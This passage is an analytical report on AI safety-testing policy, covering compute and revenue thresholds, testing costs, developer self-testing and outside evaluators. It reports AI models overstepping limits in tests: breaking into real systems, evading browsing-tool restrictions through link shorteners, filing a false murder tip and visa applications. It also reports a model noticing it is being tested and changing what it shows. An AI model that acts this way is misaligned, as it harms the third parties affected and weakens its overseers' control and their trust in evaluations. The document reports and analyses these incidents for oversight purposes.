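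The reply fails for companies that never trained a large model themselves. Birch Medical might spend $500,000 fine-tuning Alder-1. If the law then treated Birch as a developer, one round of tests at the illustrative $250,000 would add 50% to that amount, before any fixed cost. Birch would have to pay for the tests itself, however much Alder had spent on training.

A university group that gives away an open-weight model has a similar problem because it has no sales to recover the cost from. So does a company that trains a small, specialised model for designing proteins. The model may cost very little to train but still need expensive biological tests, so the cost of testing depends on the danger and has no fixed relation to the cost of training.

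The current state laws mostly exempt such developers, who fall below the thresholds for compute and revenue, but customers can still impose the cost. If Dunmore Hospital asks every supplier for the kind of test results that Alder publishes, Elm has to pay for them or give up the contract.

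## Thresholds, exemptions and shared testing

Lawmakers can exempt small developers from testing duties, give them lighter ones, or arrange for someone else to pay for the tests. These approaches work well as long as small companies make harmless models, but they fail when a company with few customers trains a model as capable as the market leader's, or when a small model is dangerous in one narrow field.

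### Compute, revenue and capability

Most laws use training compute as the threshold, partly because a developer can work it out before training begins. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

**C ≈ 6 · N · D**

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP.

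Above that figure, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, and the developer must evaluate it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, above which a model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose. Developers of models between the two figures must provide documentation and have a copyright policy, but they don't have to test for systemic risk. When the Commission published this guidance in 2025, the research group Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above the lower figure and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

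California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts). A company above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and has a few light duties. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavy duties, only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Including affiliates stops a company from avoiding the heavy duties by moving its models into a subsidiary.

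A law could instead tie duties to measured capability, as the federal government's voluntary framework does for hacking.

### Four developers and the rules that reach them

Besides Alder, the table includes three invented companies. Fern is a start-up with $3 billion from investors, very few customers, and one general-purpose model that cost $150 million in computing to train. Gorse makes a small model that designs proteins. Hazel downloads another company's open-weight model and fine-tunes it for customer service.

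| | Alder | Fern | Gorse | Hazel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10²², added to a model of 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Yearly revenue | $4 billion | $60 million | $5 million | $3 million |
| EU duty to evaluate | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| State laws | All duties | Light duties only | None | Probably none |
| Capability threshold | Covered | Covered | Covered only if it includes biology | Covered if the original model is |

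The rules treat Alder as intended, but Fern's case shows that revenue can be a poor measure of risk. Fern's model may be as capable as Alder's, and in the EU both companies have the same duty to evaluate their models. The state laws require Fern to publish a report with each new model, but the report need only give facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Fern must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but it does not have to have a safety framework or publish any test results. Even these light duties have little force in New York, because the penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* names only large frontier developers.

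New York's first version of the law would have put Fern in the same class as Alder. It defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing (A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). The legislature then replaced this definition with the revenue test, which brought the law closer to California's (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The change gave companies a simpler set of rules across the states but removed the provision that covered well-funded start-ups.

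Gorse falls outside the strictest rules because its training compute is far too low and its model is too specialised. The state laws cover only "foundation models", which must have broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. A protein model could therefore pass 10²⁶ FLOP and still not be covered. In the EU, Gorse exceeds 10²³ FLOP, but its model produces protein sequences instead of language or pictures, so it would not normally count as general-purpose. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, but only if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced general-purpose models. As a result, nobody is required to find out whether Gorse's model is dangerous.

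Hazel has added one twenty-thousandth of the original model's compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a fine-tuner takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. If it cannot estimate that figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (Freshfields). The state laws are less clear. California's definition refers to the compute that "the person has used", which suggests that Hazel counts only its own, but the law also includes both the original run and fine-tuning in the model's compute. Yet a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, which would leave Hazel's version with all the original's abilities and fewer safeguards.

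### Why compute is becoming a worse guide

A compute threshold is useful only if more training compute means more capability. Brundage and colleagues argue that this relation is weakening, because developers now get more of their gains from reinforcement learning after the main training run and from run-time computation, which lets a finished model reason for longer or make more attempts at each task.

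The existing laws partly deal with the first of these, since the EU and the states count later training towards the total. But they count all training computation equally, although a given amount of reinforcement learning may add much more hacking ability than the same amount of ordinary training. None of the thresholds includes run-time computation, which customers can buy after release to get more capability from a model. For example, the hypothetical model that broke into a network in 5% of single attempts had a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should consider the computing available at run time when they assess a model, but this helps only if the law already covers the model.

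Distillation causes a similar problem. A developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, which gives it similar abilities for a fraction of the training compute. New York's original law covered small models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost exceeded $5 million, but the amended law has no such clause.

A fixed threshold also becomes too inclusive over time, as ordinary models grow past it. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. Many of these would be well behind the frontier by then. The chairs wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures other than compute,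 and give developers a quick way to contest the presumption of risk.

The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. France and Germany pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). Any early change is therefore more likely to adjust the compute threshold than to replace it. By April, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model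 providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will, and it can include its evidence in the notice. The duties apply from the moment the model reaches the threshold, and end only if the Commission accepts the argument, when the developer hears of the decision. The developer needs test results as evidence, but ordinary benchmarks may be enough, and they cost thousands of dollars instead of hundreds of thousands.

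A capability threshold would avoid many of these problems, but it is circular, because someone has to test the model to find out whether the law requires testing. It also gives a developer that wants to stay below the threshold a reason to test badly. Requiring every developer to run a short screening test could reduce the circularity, and having a government tester run it could reduce the incentive to test badly. Even so, a developer would have to spend $150 million on training before it knew which duties the finished model would bring.

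That uncertainty is a large part of why compute appeals to lawmakers. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. The statute directs it to prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Compute does well on all three criteria. But the statute also says that "large frontier developer" should cover "well-resourced" companies, and Fern, with $3 billion in the bank, is plainly one of them. The department could recommend adding a spending or funding test to the revenue test, though the legislature would have to adopt it. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

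Brundage and colleagues suggest combining several thresholds, any one of which would trigger an audit. One could measure general capability, and others could cover particular dangers such as biology, which would bring in Gorse. They also mention that regulators with technical knowledge could quickly exempt companies that a threshold catches by mistake, but they note that such methods have their own difficulties. Quick exemptions would certainly require skilled staff. When the Commission gained its power to demand access to frontier models in August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs of the Code had called for 100 in the AI safety unit alone.

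### The jump in duties at a threshold

Suppose Fern's revenue grows from $60 million to $501 million in one year. It then takes on several duties that it would not have at $499 million. From the next January, it must write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and send the states regular reports on risks from its internal use of models. It must also pay part of the regulators' costs in New York and Illinois. Illinois will also require audits from 2028, with the duty beginning 90 days after a company first qualifies as large.

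Say the new duties cost $3 million a year and Fern keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of revenue as profit. It then needs $15 million of extra revenue to cover the cost. If it expected revenue between $500 million and $515 million, it would make more profit by delaying a few sales until January. A fast-growing company would pass through this narrow range in weeks, so the revenue threshold probably distorts very little.

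The compute threshold is easier to avoid. A developer that planned to use 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP could get below 10²⁶ by making the model 5% smaller and training it on 5% less text. Customers would hardly notice, and the company would fall outside all three state laws, even with billions in revenue. It would then have to limit later training of the same model, because that also counts toward the threshold.

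French labour law has such a threshold at 50 employees, where many duties begin, and economists have found an unusually large number of firms with 49. It is so far only a prediction that AI developers will also stay just below a threshold. Competition discourages this, since a company that wants the best model cannot stop at 10²⁶ FLOP while its rivals train with ten times as much. Avoidance is most likely among companies just behind the frontier, for which a slightly smaller model makes no commercial difference.

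Lawmakers can make the jump smaller by phasing duties in. A company could publish its test results in the first year, adopt a full framework in the second and hire an auditor in the third. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies approaching the thresholds to start preparing well in advance. Early preparation also spreads the cost, but some companies then pay for compliance before the law requires it.

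### Matching the duty to the company or to the risk

The EU's Code of Practice reduces duties in the name of proportionality, without exempting anyone entirely. Proportionality covers two principles that can conflict. Scrutiny should match the model's risk, and small and medium-sized companies should have simpler ways to comply, such as exemptions from some reporting. Both principles favor lighter duties for Elm, a small company with a modest model. For Fern, the first principle calls for as much scrutiny as Alder gets.

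Some of the relief depends on the model and is open to companies of any size. A developer can use light, automated tests at agreed points during development, and its full assessment before release need not repeat earlier assessments that still apply. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, the Code exempts its developer from some publication duties (Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*). According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that developer can also skip independent outside evaluation, as can one that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

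The "similarly safe" rule could greatly help small developers by letting them rely on tests that a larger company paid for. If Elm's model scores about as well as an older Alder model that met the Code's standard, Elm may not need an outside evaluator. But the comparison rests partly on benchmark scores, and two models with equal scores can have very different safeguards. The exception for missing evaluators is harder to defend, since a shortage of testers doesn't make a model safer.

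Small companies have complained that the promised relief is too vague. During the drafting, ACT | The App Association, a trade group, asked for predictable timelines and clear documentation requirements when dealing with the EU's AI Office. The final recital on small companies says simplified compliance "should be possible" and gives exemption from some reporting commitments as an example. A start-up cannot work out from this how much money it will save, and reporting in any case costs less than building tests.

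*The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) starts from the general test in EU law to assess how much testing a risk justifies. Under that test, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Suppose a regulator wants Fern to run a human trial to see whether its model helps novices with laboratory work. The trial is suitable if it can reveal such help. It is necessary if no easier test would work as well, so Fern could object if the model had already failed every simple biology question. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

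Only the last condition requires weighing costs against safety, and a simple calculation shows what that involves. A test is worth its cost, K, if:

**p · s · H > K**

Here p is the probability that the model causes a disaster if nobody tests it, s is the share of that risk that the test would remove, and H is the harm in dollars. If a $1 billion disaster has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a test would remove half the risk, the test is worth up to $500,000, so a $250,000 round of testing is justified. At 1 in 10,000, the limit falls to $50,000, and the same round costs more than it is worth.

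Revenue does not appear on the left side of this formula. A regulator can reasonably treat $250,000 as a heavier burden for Elm than for Alder, which raises K for Elm, but a large enough risk will still justify the test. In practice, the formula is hard to apply because nobody can say whether p is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 for a new kind of model. Mougán and colleagues warn that without an accepted method, regulators rely on their own judgement and may demand too little or too much.

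### Sharing the cost of tests

Sharing works best for the costs that are the same for every developer. In the earlier example, Elm paid $1.5 million a year in fixed costs out of a budget of $20 million. Suppose $1 million of those fixed costs went on writing and maintaining tests, and Elm and nine other developers shared that work equally. Elm's share of the cost would be $100,000, and its whole testing bill would drop from 9.75% of its budget to 5.25%. It would still have to run the tests and pay its own lawyers.

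The Code encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. Testers have also started to coordinate. According to Brundage and colleagues, eight organisations, including METR and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to work on common standards. But a common test suite has weaknesses. If the questions leak into training data, a model can score well because it has seen the answers. If every developer uses the same suite, they will all miss any dangers it doesn't cover. And a detailed test of knowledge about biological weapons may be dangerous to circulate, so its owners may be least willing to share it with the developers least able to write their own.

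A public institute can keep such tests secret and run them for everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year at the start of 2026, while METR had at most about 50 employees. Still, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety testing of frontier models. Testers with limited time choose the models that seem riskiest or that they can learn the most from, usually those of large companies, so a small developer might wait a long time for its free test.

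California also plans CalCompute, a public computing cluster at the University of California for start-ups and researchers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It could provide computing for running tests. But the computing cost of testing is already falling for developers behind the frontier, and they would still need specialists to write the tests and interpret the results.

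Fee waivers have a precedent in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application with clinical data, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. The company must have fewer than 500 employees, counting affiliates, and no approved product on the market. It still has to pay for the clinical trials, which usually cost far more than the review fee, and its drug has to meet the same standard as a large company's.

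New York and Illinois already give small AI developers similar relief by dividing the cost of running their laws among large frontier developers only. Unlike the drug regulator, the two states also exempt small developers from producing the evidence. A fee waiver like the drug regulator's would not have helped Elm much with its $1.5 million in fixed costs, because most of that money does not go to a regulator.

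The largest savings come from having the developer run shared tests once. If 500 companies use Alder-1 and each spends $100,000 checking whether it helps with weapons, together they spend $50 million on the same check. Alder has better access to the model and could run the check once for perhaps $1 million. Each deployer could then concentrate on testing its own use. Dunmore Hospital, for example, would check drug doses. The EU AI Act supports this division of work by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give downstream companies documents on what the model can and cannot do.

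Exempting model developers can undo the saving from shared testing. The EU does not require developers of free, open-source models below the systemic-risk level to give technical documentation to downstream companies. This helps a university group with no sales, but every company that builds on its model must work out the model's limits for itself or do without that information.

### Whether small developers should be exempt

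Supporters of exemptions say imposing the same duties on every company would entrench the largest ones. Evidence from financial audits and privacy law partly supports them, since fixed costs fell hardest on small firms and sometimes drove them out of the market. Supporters can also argue that a company well behind the frontier creates little new danger, because anyone seeking help with an attack could already use a stronger model. California's legislature adopted this reasoning when it said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

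The argument is strong for Elm but weak for Fern, which is at the frontier. It is also incomplete for companies behind the frontier, because a stronger model may have filters and account monitoring that a small company's open-weight release lacks, so the weaker model can be more useful to an attacker. California's lawmakers acknowledge in the same statute that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. New York goes further and exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research on AI, however capable the model is.

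Helping small developers pay for tests is a better way to protect competition than leaving dangerous models untested. Lawmakers could require testing based on a model's risk and assign the bill based on the developer's wealth. Gorse would then have to test its protein model for dangerous uses at a common fund's expense, while Fern would pay for its own tests out of its investors' $3 billion. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy on the industry could support a substantial expansion of outside auditing, but they don't recommend any payment model because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives work. A fund also wouldn't ease the shortage of qualified testers at first, so Gorse might still wait months for one.

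## Tests that developers run on their own models

Developers usually still run the tests on their own models, regardless of who pays. California's law accepts this because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, but the law also empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims.

### Why developers are well placed to test

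Alder's staff can examine Alder-1 while it is still in training. They have the training data, a saved copy from each week, and a version that never refuses a request. If the score on the practice network jumps between week six and week eight, they can check what data they added in between and train a copy without it. An outsider who receives the finished model can measure only the final score.

Early results are also more useful. In week eight, Alder can still change the rest of training, start building filters, and tighten security around the parameters before anyone has much reason to steal them. Its engineers may already be using the model to write code, so some of the danger begins months before release.

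Alder can run a new test on the day someone thinks of it, while an outsider first needs a contract and a secure connection. Alder's engineers also know the system's quirks. If Alder-1 fails on the practice network because a tool cuts off long commands, the person who built the tool may spot the fault within an hour, while an outside tester may conclude that the model can't hack.

Some findings are dangerous in themselves. A tester who gets a workable toxin recipe from the model has to keep it secret, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny, accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. These concerns are a good reason to keep such findings from the public, but a weaker reason to keep them from a government tester with classified facilities.

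These advantages help a developer find problems, but they don't give it a reason to look for problems that would delay the launch, or to tell anyone about them.

### A system card from June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. The model was the most capable Anthropic had trained. The card covers evaluations under the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and tests of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic ran an automated alignment assessment to look for behaviour such as deception and cooperation with misuse. In such assessments, one model typically plays the user in many invented situations and another scores the replies.

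Because of the abilities the model showed in tests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block high-risk tasks. It lifted the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5 and gave that version only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic later released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same way.

The alignment findings did not hold back the release. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said the level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. It expected the same level in Fable 5 because the underlying model is identical.

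The capability findings are easier to believe, since restricting a model costs the company sales, although a sceptic could answer that "too powerful for the public" is also good advertising. The alignment finding is harder to judge from outside, partly because it relies on a comparison with an older model. Anthropic's next *System Card* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, in turn compares the new model with Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing very low alignment risk. It reports that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new concerning alignment properties. Such comparisons save work, but any error in the older assessment carries over to the newer one.

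Six days later, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 was one of several models that had broken into real computer systems during pre-deployment cybersecurity tests. Anthropic presumably already had the records of those tests when it published the June card.

### How self-testing fails

Developers can miss a problem because they have no test for it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. According to OpenAI, the new version had done well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for flattery, and the company launched the update because the other results were good.

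Weak attempts to draw out an ability are harder to notice, because a low score looks like good news. OpenAI noted how much scores depend on the scaffold when it published a corrected version of the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench in August 2024. On a smaller version of the benchmark, GPT-4 had solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. A developer that tested only with the early scaffold would have underestimated the model's score by a factor of about ten.

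That case shows how large the error can be, but OpenAI was revealing the error rather than taking advantage of it. The suspicion that developers test weakly on purpose is based on their incentives. Stronger testing takes more staff time and can delay a launch but never speed it up.

Developers also leave results out of their reports. Earlier Anthropic system cards gave results for three families of extreme scenarios, designed to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, from October 2025, did not report these results in full. Anthropic's explanation, which the software developer Willison reproduced on his website, was that the model had often remarked that it was being tested, so the company did not trust its behaviour to be representative of real situations. The reason is sound and Anthropic stated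 it openly, but readers would have learned more from the full results with the same warning. Other reports have come late, such as Google's model card (its equivalent of a system card) for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it published about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025.

Leaving out failed attempts can also make published results misleading. Suppose a weak filter has a one-in-five chance of passing Alder's test. If Alder tests five equally weak versions, the chance that at least one passes is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). A system card that mentions only the pass would make the filter look effective.

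Launch dates put pressure on testers even when everyone is honest. In July 2024, The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of the original GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

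There is less evidence for groupthink. People who have built a model together, own shares in the company and work in the same office as the launch team may agree too easily about what is dangerous. This is plausible, but if everyone misses the same danger, nobody writes an objection that an investigator could find. With the flattering update, some testers did notice a problem, and the company released the model anyway.

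### Claude's actions on real systems

Testing can itself cause harm. An evaluation partner built cybersecurity exercises for Anthropic in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two organisations left the test environment connected to the internet, and Claude attacked real systems while trying to complete the exercises.

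Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three break-ins when it searched about 141,000 transcripts (step-by-step records of what a model did). Anthropic ran the search after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and disclosed the three break-ins on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR, the non-profit evaluator. In them, staff found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. They then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found nothing else as severe.

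Only the developer could have searched its records on that scale so quickly. But Anthropic found the fourth case only because it was preparing files for an outsider. Claude may also miss faults in its own conduct that a different reviewer would catch.

Claude had been told that the targets were simulated, which might excuse its attacks. To test this, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and attacked anyway. Anthropic considered the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because Claude kept to the exercise, hid nothing and in some cases tried to stop.

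A second group of incidents came to light in late September, and on 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

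In one case, staff told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site, it filled in a form claiming that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Haiku 4.5 had already been on the market for nine months, but an unreleased model with the same instructions could have done the same. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) adds that a model under test submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website.

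| What Claude did | When | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into a real system | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| Filed one visa application | May | Late September | 8 October |
| Sent a false murder tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October |
| Filed 19 visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October |

Anthropic told the police about the tip 81 days after Claude sent it, and told the State Department about the first application more than four months after it was submitted. Anthropic took most of that time to notice the incidents, then reported them within roughly one to two weeks. The damage was small, but little of that was due to Anthropic. The police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the State Department had not processed any of the applications.

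Some changes predate the October report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new filter that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also paused some training and reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work. Such a filter might not have stopped the false tip, because Haiku 4.5 had permission to browse and used an ordinary form. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

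The White House responded by telling all AI companies that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. Curi and colleagues point out that officials did not say what would happen to a company that did not disclose an incident.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing evidence against itself, including one full break-in transcript. But its October report shows how much control a developer keeps over its own disclosures. The report gives few details and does not name the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Readers therefore cannot check Anthropic's judgement that the impact was minimal. The public learned about the visa applications from a State Department official.

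Having outsiders run the tests would not have removed the danger. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aircraft makers have long checked some of their own products. Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that the design meets its safety rules. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part, so it appoints people in the industry to do some of the work. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing selects and pays employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX accidents, about 1,500 Boeing employees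 did this work, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and further forward than on earlier models, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In the original design, it could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and the software could repeat the movement many times. The FAA group that set pilot training requirements did not know about the change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

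Meanwhile the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. It had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans early in the project, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. It approved the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to push down the noses of a Lion Air plane and an Ethiopian Airlines plane, and the crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS movement within four seconds. Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that one of the company's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator session and judged that the result could be catastrophic. They also reported that some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in that role reported undue pressure.

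FAA engineers might have missed the design flaw too. But under delegation, the people who knew about the test worked for the company whose schedule it threatened.

The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the angle became too steep. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. The law also requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the agency's behalf, bars managers from interfering with those employees' work, and protects whistleblowers at manufacturers. The FAA can no longer delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

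Congress reformed delegation but did not end it. It had reason to keep the system, under which no passenger died in a crash on a US airline between February 2009 and April 2018. After the reforms, however, an expert panel found in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganised approval unit still left room for retaliation against employees who raised concerns.

The comparison with AI is closest on pressure and on who knows what, but it fails on authority. The FAA had a standard to apply and could refuse approval. For large aircraft, a failure that would destroy the plane must be extremely unlikely, and engineers aim for less than one in a billion flight hours. AI has no comparable figure. No federal statute requires approval of AI models, so no US regulator has delegated approval to Alder. Alder's testers therefore face the same pressures as Boeing's employees, with fewer checks on their work.

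AI models also differ from aircraft as objects of testing. An aircraft does not respond differently because it is being certified, while Haiku 4.5 often recognised its tests. Aircraft crashes are public and independent investigators recover the flight recorders, whereas the false murder tip went unnoticed until Anthropic searched its own records. AI is easier in one respect, because a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, though it cannot recall an open-weight model.

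### What makes a developer's results more credible

Penalties for false statements change the developer's calculation. Alder saves money by hiding a bad result if:

**d · L > q · P**

As before, d is the number of days of delay and L is the loss per day. P is the penalty and q is the probability that someone finds out.

Suppose an honest report would delay Alder-1 by 30 days at $1 million a day. California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. A single violation would cost Alder at most as much as one day of delay, so lying would be cheaper even if it were certain to be detected. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue for supplying misleading information to the Commission. With revenue of $4 billion, Alder could be fined up to $120 million. At that maximum,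 hiding the result would cost more on average than reporting it if the chance of detection were above 25%. The calculation leaves out lost customers, lawsuits and conscience, all of which favour honesty. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, and the fine was about a tenth of that total.

Whistleblower protection raises q, because Alder's own testers are the most likely to know about a hidden result. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit agreements to threaten departing employees with losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. It dropped the terms after journalists exposed them. California now forbids retaliation against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous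 internal channel. The protection does not cover contractors, such as the extra red-teamers Alder hires for a launch.

Neither measure does much about weak testing. If Alder makes one lazy attempt at the practice network and accurately reports a failure, it has not lied, and its staff may have nothing to report. Readers can recognise the weakness only if Alder publishes its method, including the number of attempts, the tools, the hours of expert work, the model version, and any tests it ran but left out of its report. Alder can publish all of this while keeping dangerous questions secret. It can also commit to its tests and pass marks before it sees the results, which makes it harder to drop a failed test or lower a pass mark afterwards.

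## Tests run by governments, auditors and rival companies

Even if Alder publishes its full method, readers still have to trust the company about the results. An outside tester can rerun the tests or write different ones. How much outside testing adds depends on what the developer lets the tester see and publish, and on whether anyone has to act on a bad result.

### Who tests from outside

| Tester | What it sees | What it may publish | What it can do about a bad result |
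|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Unreleased models, often with safeguards off | Its own reports, minus details that would help attackers | Warn the developer and the British government |
| US CAISI | Unreleased models with reduced safeguards, if needed in classified settings | Selected reports; other results go to the developer and the government | Warn the developer and other agencies |
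| METR | Unreleased models, sometimes with the model's reasoning and company information | Its own reports, sometimes only with the developer's approval | Advise the developer |
| Apollo Research | Early versions of unreleased models | Often a summary in the developer's system card | Advise the developer |
| Transluce | For its 2026 study, models available to customers | Its own research | Criticise in public |
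| Rival companies | In 2025, each other's released models with some safeguards relaxed | Their findings about each other | Criticise in public |

None of these testers can block a release. CAISI comes closest because it is part of the Department of Commerce, which used export controls to take two Anthropic models out of public use in June 2026. Developers therefore have some reason to fear a bad result from CAISI, even though their agreements with it are voluntary.

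The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years. A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), calls AISI's testing team the largest of any government-backed AI body. AISI is not a regulator, and companies give it access by choice.

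The smaller organisations specialise. METR mainly measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model pursues a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, studies how models behave and builds tools for doing so.

Outside testers who get more access to a model may have less freedom to publish. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report, a condition that METR disclosed. Transluce did not need anyone's approval for its 2026 study, but it had no inside information.

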